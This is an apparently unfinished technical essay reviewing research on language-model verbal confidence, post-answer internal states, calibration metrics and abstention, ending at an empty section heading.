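# Training a language model's post-answer confidence state to track correctness without losing selective abstention

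## The training proposal and the ideas it rests on

A user can ask a large language model how sure it is of an answer it has just given. Researchers and developers often treat the reply as a measure of reliability, since getting it takes only one extra question and works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. These replies tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, with a larger gap on hard tasks.

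Suppose someone asks a model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers four names. The question comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which adapts SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into a multiple-choice test. The test's correct option is Michael Sugeno, and Kazuo Tanaka is a plausible wrong one. In this hypothetical case, the model picks Tanaka. When asked how likely that answer is to be right, it replies "Almost certain". It can then show the answer to the user or say "I don't know", and it shows the answer. The user now has a wrong name with a strong assurance attached, and cannot tell this assurance from the ones that came with right answers.

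One remedy is to train the model to report lower confidence in such cases. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that this may not be enough. Just after a model finishes an answer, before anyone asks about confidence, it already has an internal state (the post-answer state) that its later confidence report draws on. Researchers can also use this state to predict whether the model will show or withhold the answer. In Kumaran's experiments, the state tracked the model's readiness to stand by the answer more closely than the answer's correctness. The proposal is therefore to train the state as well as the reported confidence, so that the state tracks correctness more closely while the model keeps its ability to withhold unreliable answers.

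Kumaran raised this proposal at the end of the paper as a question for future work and did not test any training method. The experiments also did not identify what produces the pattern. Kumaran guesses that current training rewards confidence-like signals for regulating style, caution and abstention, without requiring those signals to match the truth. No published study appears to have trained this exact confidence state and also measured abstention.

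### Reading and changing what happens inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a place in the sequence, its token position, and for each position the model maintains a list of several thousand numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

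Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it activations. An internal state is identified by its position in the text and its layer. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that appears in much of this work, has layers numbered up to 61. The post-answer state is at the first position after the answer. The state at any position depends only on that position and the ones before it, so a later request for confidence cannot have affected the post-answer state.

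To find out what a state contains, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a list of fitted weights v and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

s = σ(v · h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe of this form to predict whether an answer was right, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran cautions that a successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. Even when the activations do encode the information, the model may not use it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, could decode correctness and confidence even at positions where altering the activations had no effect on the model's report.

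Steering tests whether a model uses the confidence information in its activations. Researchers subtract the average activation over low-confidence cases from the average over high-confidence cases to get a direction v. They then add v to the residual stream while the model runs, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. If behaviour changes, the model's computation is sensitive to that direction. In the abstention study that supplied the award question, Kumaran and colleagues built such a direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and steering towards low confidence made it abstain more.

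Steering ends when the researcher stops applying it. Training makes a lasting change, because it alters the weights, the stored numbers from which each layer computes its update. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower task. A cheap form of it is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

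W' = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but training a rank-8 addition to it involves learning only 65,536. Researchers can also remove the addition after training, which makes it easy to compare the model with and without it.

Some fine-tuning shows the model examples with the desired output. Reinforcement learning works differently: the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest version for factual or mathematical questions the reward is z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a variant called RLCR that also scores the confidence c the model states:

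R = z − (c − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%, so the model gets a higher reward by lowering its stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The reward does not depend directly on the post-answer state. Training may change the stated confidence by changing that state, or by changing only the later steps that turn the state into words, and the reward is the same in both cases.

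### Confidence and its measures

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. Kumaran collected it both as a whole number from 0 to 100 and as one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens, so the model doesn't have to be asked how confident it is. In a multiple-choice test, the model gives each option a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature on a separate set of questions to make the probabilities match observed accuracy. If the raw scores for four options are 6, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets 97% without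 rescaling and 47% with a temperature of 5. A temperature of 5 is realistic, since Kumaran fitted temperatures between 3.4 and 7.8 for models answering without written-out reasoning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its verbal confidence is not, or the reverse.

Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers to which a model gives 70%, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

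ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages (c − z)² over single answers, so lower is better. It has a property that explains its popularity as a training target. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected score for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

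The model controls only the last term, which vanishes when c equals p. Honest reporting is the best policy.

AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

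Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining. It should be reported alongside accuracy on the answered questions, because a model can avoid nearly all errors by answering almost nothing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make a model abstain. One is an external rule that withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, which lets an operator adjust coverage by changing the threshold. The other is to train the model itself to abstain.

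### Calibrated and still unable to sort answers

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the standard example of why calibration is not enough. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to withhold.

Three models could give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in the confidence they report. The first assigns 60% to every answer. The second assigns 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. The third assigns 100% to the six right answers and 90% to the four wrong ones.

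| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Best use for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | None: whatever share it withholds, 60% of the rest are right on average |
| 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | Answer half the questions, 80% right |
| 100% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 | Answer six of the ten, all right |

ECE cannot distinguish the top two rows. The Brier score can, but it puts the bottom row last, even though only that row's signal would let the model withhold every error and keep every right answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also argues that calibration and ranking are logically independent. Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. Once someone has noticed the pattern, rescaling can turn 90% into 5%, but it cannot rank answers that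 all have the same confidence.

Something close to the constant signal occurs in practice, with worse calibration. Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B, a later Google model, for numeric confidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test. Of 296 valid replies, 292 were "100". The answers were right 60% of the time, and the AUROC was 0.502. Replacing every "100" with "60" would nearly eliminate the calibration error but would not help identify the wrong answers. The same model's log-probability confidence reached an AUROC of 0.80 on a larger set of 500 questions from that test, so the model had a usable signal that its reported confidence did not reflect.

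Training can also improve calibration without making confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with the RLCR reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, so the run would have looked successful if judged by calibration alone. The model had shifted its confidence reports among a few values it used often until their average roughly matched its accuracy.

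If a model's confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, reducing errors by abstaining requires discarding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 and a model that errs on 25% of questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, the loss was about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

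### The two requirements

The proposal requires the model's post-answer confidence state to track correctness and the model to keep abstaining selectively. A signal read from that state should rank right answers above wrong ones on questions the model did not see in training. Raising or lowering the state's average level does not count as tracking correctness.

Abstention must also stay selective. The model must keep withholding wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, while showing enough answers to be useful. Models differ greatly in how much selectivity they have to preserve. In Kumaran's SimpleQA test, OpenAI's GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. These rates imply an accuracy of about 80% on the answers it showed, up from 64% overall, at a coverage (the share of answers shown) of 28%. Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right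 ones, which raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, so preserving the existing behaviour would be an undemanding goal for a model like that.

A post-answer state that tracks correctness doesn't guarantee that the model will abstain when it should, or vice versa. Training could make correctness easy to read from the state while the model's decision to answer still depends on something else. A probe would then improve, but users would see the same errors as before. Training could also produce a model that uses some other signal to withhold the appropriate answers at the right rate, while its post-answer state tracks correctness no better than it did at the start. A successful method has to meet both requirements in the same model, and the decision to withhold has to draw on the state that training has changed.

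## The internal state a model forms just after it answers

Training the post-answer state is worthwhile only if the model uses that state when it reports its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran et al.) tests this by comparing two hypotheses about when a model works out its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates the question and answer only when asked for its confidence, so there would be no stored confidence for training to change. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer while finishing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

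All the authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, the main model in the experiments. They disclose this in the paper, and other researchers can repeat the tests because Gemma's weights are public.

### Why the newline after the answer is a clean test

In the main experiments, the prompt first tells the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. The question, the answer and a newline follow. The prompt then asks for a confidence rating, lists the ten phrases the model can choose from, and ends with "Confidence:". The post-answer state is the model's internal state at the newline, before the prompt asks for a rating. The model produces its rating from the final colon.

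Gemma and similar models use causal attention, which prevents later text from affecting earlier states. If usable confidence information is already present at the newline, the model computed it without any sign that someone would ask for a rating.

This test differs slightly from ordinary use. Gemma first produced its answers under a prompt that began with the confidence instructions, and the researchers then pasted those answers into the new prompt. They argue that supplying an answer creates the same state as generating it, but that is strictly true only when the preceding text is identical, which it wasn't here. The experiments therefore measured the state that forms when the model reads its own answer back. The causal-attention argument still holds, because nothing about confidence comes before the newline in the new prompt.

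### Experiments on Gemma 3 27B

The questions were short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, and Gemma had to give its rating without any reasoning. It answered 77.4% of 7,858 questions correctly. Its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried some information about accuracy.

The researchers built a steering direction from 25 trials in which Gemma rated its confidence "Almost certain" and 25 in which it chose "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction captures a difference in confidence, not correctness. They then added the direction or its reverse at one position and one layer at a time. At the newline, this raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The just-in-time hypothesis predicts no effect there, since the model would not yet have computed any confidence. At the final colon, steering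 worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline or at a colon in the middle of the rating instructions. It did work at the last token of the answer, but this result is hard to interpret because changing that token's activations may also change how the model represents the answer's meaning.

**Patching.** Steering shows that an added signal can change the rating. Patching tests whether the state's own contents can produce it. The researchers replaced the input for each answer token with an average from 100 other trials, so that the model could no longer tell what the answer was. In 200 trials where Gemma had been confident, the rating fell to the lowest phrase. They then put back the original activations at a single position and layer, left everything else corrupted, and measured

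recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the post-answer state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, a rating that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.24. Restoring the activations at the token after the newline recovered −1.4%, effectively none. Restoring those at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because late activations at that position directly produce the rating.

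The researchers used mean ablation to test whether the model's ratings depend on its post-answer state. They left the answer intact and replaced only that state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever is specific to the current answer. This partly disrupted the ratings, most of all at layer 25, while the same replacement at the next token had no effect. Since the disruption was only partial, other layers or positions probably hold some of the same information.

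The results so far don't show whether the newline holds the model's confidence or only a summary of the answer's content, from which the model works out its confidence later. To test this, the researchers moved the post-answer state from one trial into another. If the state held only content, the swap should disrupt the rating by about the same amount whatever the confidence in the source trial. Instead, states from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings in high-confidence trials, and states from high-confidence trials raised the ratings in low-confidence ones. Both shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between trials with similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26 and did not appear at the token after the newline. The researchers matched the trials for question and answer length, though they had only 221 low-confidence trials and had to reuse some.

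The last experiment used attention blocking to trace the route the information takes. The researchers used a shorter prompt to ask for a digit from 0 to 9, and prevented one position from attending to another across 12 consecutive layers at a time.

| Blocked connection | Trials in which the reported digit changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newline from the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
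| Final colon from the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon from the question and answer | About 10%, the same as for a control token | None beyond the control |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon. In the original prompt, however, more than a hundred tokens separate the newline from the colon. Blocking the colon's connection to the newline had no effect with that prompt, but blocking every later token's connection to the newline changed 20% of ratings, so the information probably travels through some of the tokens in between. Blocking every later token's connection to the last answer token changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% when the newline's connection was left open.

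Kumaran and colleagues say that these results rule out just-in-time computation at the colon. But blocking only the colon would not detect a model that evaluated the answer again at one of the tokens in between. The steering and swap results are stronger evidence because they show changing what is stored at the newline changes the later report. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, describing cached retrieval as the dominant route in the settings tested, not the only one.

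Interventions like these can mislead if they push activations to values the model never normally reaches. The paper reports that all the changes stayed within natural variation, but its own figures contain an exception at the stronger steering setting. The cosine similarity between the original and changed activations (1 means they point the same way) was as low as 0.992 at that setting, while 90% of natural pairs of trials fell between 0.998 and 1.000. Shifts of similar size at the token after the newline left the rating unchanged, which is better evidence that the effects are not just general disruption.

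### Whether the state repeats the answer's probabilities

One test examined whether the post-answer state merely copies the probability of the answer tokens, in which case researchers could use log-probability confidence instead. It looked at the token just before the answer, whose final activations determine the first answer token. Steering, patching and ablation at that position had no effect on the rating. A linear regression on its activations explained about 20% of the variance in verbal confidence, compared with about 75% for the newline.

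The researchers also summarised the answer tokens' log-probabilities by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence. Adding the post-answer state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. This analysis used different regression settings from the one that gave 75%, so the 38% and 75% cannot be compared directly. The rating Gemma had given the same answer in the earlier run explained 40%.

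The mean log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so the extra 38% does not mean that the state is more accurate than the log-probabilities. The six summaries also cover only the tokens that Gemma generated, so the state could still reflect the probabilities of alternative answers that Gemma did not give.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result using a distinction from research on human decisions. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence as the decision. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision, much as a person might judge someone else's performance. For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer tokens. A second-order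 signal would evaluate the finished answer and could disagree with it. Similarly, a person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

A second-order signal can still be biased. People often become more confident in an option because they chose it, and earlier experiments found a similar bias in language models. First-order signals can also work well. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied simple choices, such as which of two patches has higher contrast, and measured the difference between the raw scores a model gave to the two options. With stronger evidence, this difference was larger for right answers and smaller for wrong ones, as a standard theory of ideal decisions predicts. When a model could abstain on the contrast task, it withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly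 those with small score differences. Its accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% overall. The paper suggests that models have both kinds of signal, and that verbal confidence adds a further evaluation to the first-order one.

### Other models and the limits of the evidence

The main pattern also appeared when the researchers asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100, and when they replaced the trivia questions with BigMath (a set of mathematics problems) or MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic subjects). On MMLU, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, swaps raised low ratings but did little to lower high ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, every intervention at the newline had an effect, though steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma.

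Patching and swapping the post-answer state changed the confidence of Magistral Small, a Mistral AI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, but ablating the state had no effect. Confidence information built up along the written reasoning and was about as easy to read from the last reasoning token as from the newline. The model can probably recover its confidence from the reasoning when the newline holds nothing useful. If the proposed training changed only the post-answer state, it might therefore leave such a model's confidence reports mostly unchanged. Most of the experiments used short answers without reasoning, so they show little about how common this is.

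The researchers also kept the wording of each prompt fixed and did not test paraphrases or instructions to sound more or less certain. Prompt format can matter a great deal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

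Because of causal attention, the post-answer state is the same for every confidence format if the prompt specifies the format after the question and answer. Any difference between the reports then comes from the readout, the later computation that turns the state into a rating. Training the state to track correctness would therefore not be enough to make confidence reports agree across formats.

### What the state reveals about the model's errors

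A model could use its confidence to decide when to check its work. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the post-answer state plays a part in this. The researchers were again all affiliated with Google DeepMind, and the main model was again Gemma 3 27B. Gemma first answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. It was then shown each answer, judged whether it was correct ("Y" or "N"), and answered the question again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

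A purely first-order system could detect some of its own errors. When there are many possible answers, even the most probable one may have a low probability, and a model could treat that as a warning. The study therefore goes too far in arguing that such a system could not detect its errors because the answer it chose is by definition the one its signal favoured. The measured results are more convincing. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the log-probabilities of the answer tokens did not separate the errors it caught from those it accepted (AUROC 0.48), while verbal confidence did so fairly well (0.74).

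The researchers then trained linear probes on the post-answer state and compared the probes' predictions with the best they could make without the activations. The measures they used for this baseline included log-probabilities, verbal confidence and, where it varied, whether the first answer was right. The figures below are AUROC values.

| What is being predicted | Gemma, outside measures | Gemma, post-answer state | Qwen, outside measures | Qwen, post-answer state |
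|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Whether the second answer is right, when the model changed a wrong one | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The model forms this state before the prompt asks it to check anything, yet the state strongly predicts the model's later verdict. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma later favoured "Y" over "N", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers trained the probe on the model's verdicts. Still, a state that predicts the verdicts this well must also reflect their mistakes, including the many wrong answers that Gemma accepts. Kumaran could also predict abstention from this same state.

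The table's last row is about whether the model can fix an error once it decides to change its answer. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its verbal confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which new answers were right, but the post-answer state predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614.

Predictions were much better in two other tests. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 when another model, GPT-4o, supplied the wrong answers, and 0.86 on part of MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The GPT-4o result is less informative because Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may mainly have detected that Gemma knew the answer. The researchers also checked whether general knowledge could explain their main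 result, by sampling 20 answers to each question and measuring how often Gemma got it right. The state still improved predictions after they accounted for this. But the other measures in that check already reached an AUROC of 0.915, so the check appears to cover a much broader set of answers than the 856 changed errors. The evidence that the state identifies which of its own trivia errors a model can fix therefore comes mainly from the modest figures in the last row.

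The researchers also tested whether the state helps cause error detection. They measured detection with d′, a statistic that is 0 when the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and rises as it separates them better. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring only the post-answer state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Ablating the state without corrupting the answer had no detectable effect. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token reduced d′ from about 1.2 to 0.82, and ablating both it and the post-answer state reduced d′ to 0.31. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so either can partly replace the other. The interventions tested only whether the model detects an error, not whether the state helps it find the right answer.

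### How training could damage this information

The simplest way to make the state track correctness is to train it on z, a label that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose Gemma gives two wrong answers, and it would correct one on a second attempt but has no better answer for the other. Both get the label 0, so training on z doesn't teach the model to keep the two states distinct.

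The mathematics shows where the risk comes from. Suppose the training applies a linear probe with weights v, s = σ(v · h), to the post-answer state h and uses the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Each training step then tries to move the state in proportion to

(z − s) · v

For both wrong answers, z is 0, so the loss pushes the state in the direction −v. The loss doesn't directly target information in other directions, so that information could remain intact, but nothing in the loss preserves it. Training can move the state only by changing the model's weights, and the same weights also produce the information about which errors the model can fix.

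The probe directions give little evidence that training could change Gemma's verdict without changing the information about how reliably it can answer a question. The directions that predict the two have a cosine similarity of 0.007 at layer 30, but two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional state typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.014 in size, so a value near zero is expected by default. Information about correctable errors also seems to lie in different directions for different tasks. A probe that predicted successful corrections on TriviaQA was close to guessing on MNLI (AUROC 0.55), and a probe from MNLI was no better on TriviaQA (0.48), so a training method could not protect this information by leaving a single direction untouched.

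Neither study trained a model, so neither measured how large any damage would be. An evaluation of only correctness and abstention could miss the damage, because the model might withhold more of its wrong answers and look safer while losing the ability to tell which ones it could have corrected. To detect this, researchers would have to let the model attempt a second answer before and after training, and compare how many of its errors it fixes.

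## Whether that state follows correctness or readiness to commit

The case for training the post-answer state depends on what the state follows now. Kumaran argues that it follows correctness only weakly and mainly follows commit-readiness, the model's disposition to stand by an answer and show it to a user. The argument starts from the model's behaviour. If a confidence report estimates correctness, it should predict whether an answer is right at least roughly as well as it predicts what the model will do with the answer.

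### The two-phase experiment

The design borrows from experiments on confidence in rodents. An animal judges which of two odours dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Experimenters measure its confidence by its willingness to wait, so they have no separate report to compare with the behaviour. With a language model, they can collect both a report and a behavioural measure.

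In the first phase, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Neither prompt mentions abstention. In the second phase, the model sees the same question and answer in another call and chooses whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The standard prompt includes an instruction to be very careful because some questions have no correct option. This warning was false in the SimpleQA test, where every question had a correct option.

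Kumaran ran the experiment on eight model configurations. Four answered SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro questions without written-out reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. The other four reasoned before answering: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. These four also answered hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions with free-form answers.

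Each confidence signal receives two AUROC values from the same trials, one for separating the answers the model later shows from those it withholds, and one for separating right answers from wrong ones. The decision–truth gap is the difference between them:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

On SimpleQA, the phrases Gemma 4 chose to rate its confidence predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.796 and correctness with one of 0.533, a gap of +0.26. Its log-probability confidence predicted the decision slightly less well than it predicted correctness, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.66. The gaps for all the models that answered without reasoning were as follows.

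| Test | Model | Verbal confidence, phrases | Verbal confidence, 0–100 | Log-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 (almost every rating was 100) | +0.02 |
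| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Kumaran set 0.05 in advance as the smallest gap that would count. The gap for phrase ratings exceeded this in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, and the gap for numeric ratings did in six of the seven usable ones. The gap for log-probability confidence exceeded it in two, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The paper's text describes the log-probability gaps as near zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations, which does not match its table. The contrast between ratings and log-probabilities is still clear, but weaker for some models than the text suggests. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's log-probabilities predicted its abstentions as well as its numeric ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.84 for each.

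The false warning in the prompt doesn't explain the result. Without it, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. The gaps for verbal confidence still stayed positive in nearly every combination, and the median for phrase ratings was +0.16.

The reasoning models gave only phrase ratings. Their gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, again with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on HLE, at −0.08, where the model gave almost every answer the same rating. Log-probabilities are harder to use for reasoning models, because after reasoning they usually put nearly all the probability on one option. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and had the model answer at once. The resulting log-probabilities were sometimes poor predictors. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the gap was near zero because they predicted neither correctness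 (AUROC 0.54) nor abstention (AUROC 0.51) well. Kumaran treats log-probabilities as only a partial point of comparison for these models.

### Two explanations for the gap

A positive gap can arise without any separate readiness to commit. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. Even perfectly calibrated confidence would predict correctness less well, because some answers with an 80% chance of being right are wrong.

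Kumaran acknowledges this and compares two accounts. Let t be the model's evidence that the answer is true, and c the confidence it reports. In the first account, the report is that evidence plus noise e:

c = t + e

In the second, the report also contains a component d that reflects readiness to commit and has no relation to correctness:

c = t + d

In both accounts, the model withholds its answer when c falls below a threshold. To distinguish them, Kumaran uses log-probability confidence as a proxy for t and fits a linear regression that predicts verbal confidence from it. The residual is the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence does not explain. Kumaran argues that under the first account this residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. Under the second account, it should still predict abstention.

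For the phrase ratings, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49, about chance. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing what log-probability confidence shared with the phrase ratings. That residual predicted abstention at 0.63 and correctness at 0.69. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence is partly tied to commitment, as the second account holds, while log-probabilities predict abstention largely because they predict correctness.

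The argument's first step is flawed. As Kumaran defines them, the two accounts have the same mathematical form, except that one equation has e where the other has d. If the model compares c with a threshold, the noise in c affects the decision, so the residual should predict abstention under the first account too. If t and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the threshold makes the model withhold half its answers, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83. To match the observed median of 0.64, the noise would need to make up only about a tenth of the variation in c.

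Kumaran's prediction holds if the noise enters only when the model puts its confidence into words and doesn't affect the later decision. The results count against this, because the residual predicted a decision the model made in a separate call. Something unrelated to correctness therefore affects both the report and the decision. It could be a disposition to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. In the award example, a model might find the name Kazuo Tanaka familiar, take the answer to be right, report high confidence and show the answer. Across many such cases, the residual would predict the decision but not whether the answer was correct. Kumaran partly allows for this, noting that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

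If the state is an inaccurate estimate of correctness, correcting it should improve both the model's reported confidence and its decisions about when to abstain. If the state instead reflects a separate disposition to commit or hold back, training it to track correctness could weaken something the model uses to abstain.

### How well log-probabilities stand in for truth

The residual analysis also depends on log-probability confidence being a good measure of the model's evidence. Kumaran replies that it needs to capture only most of the correctness information in verbal confidence, and the data support this for models that answer without reasoning. When Kumaran used all three confidence signals together to predict correctness, log-probability confidence alone contributed 42–87% of what they could explain, while the verbal measures contributed a median of 2% that the other signals lacked.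 If the verbal reports contained much evidence about correctness beyond log-probability confidence, their residuals would also have predicted correctness, and most did not. The clearest exceptions were on MMLU-Pro, where the residual AUROC for correctness was 0.575 for Gemma 3's phrase ratings and 0.586 for Qwen 3's numeric ones.

In some combinations the residual predicted correctness worse than chance. For Gemma 4's phrase ratings, the AUROC was 0.41 on SimpleQA and 0.40 on MMLU-Pro, so higher verbal confidence went with more errors once log-probability confidence was accounted for. Kumaran counts this against the first account, since missing truth evidence would push the AUROC above 0.5. But the result fits neither account exactly, because under both the remaining component should have no relation to correctness.

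The size of that component also varies by model. Removing the part shared with log-probabilities barely reduced how well Gemma 4's phrase ratings predicted abstention on SimpleQA (from 0.80 to 0.77), but it removed most of the predictive power of GPT-4o's ratings (from 0.71 to 0.54). A training method might therefore have much less to correct in one model than in another.

For reasoning models, log-probabilities are too weak a stand-in to support the same conclusion. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both. Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro is an extreme case, with an AUROC of 0.70 for verbal confidence and 0.54 for log-probabilities. After Kumaran removed the variation associated with whether each answer was right, verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But a right-or-wrong label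 doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer, so this control leaves much of the model's graded evidence in place. The results for reasoning models therefore don't clearly show why verbal confidence predicts abstention beyond what correctness explains.

### What the activations in Gemma 4 contain

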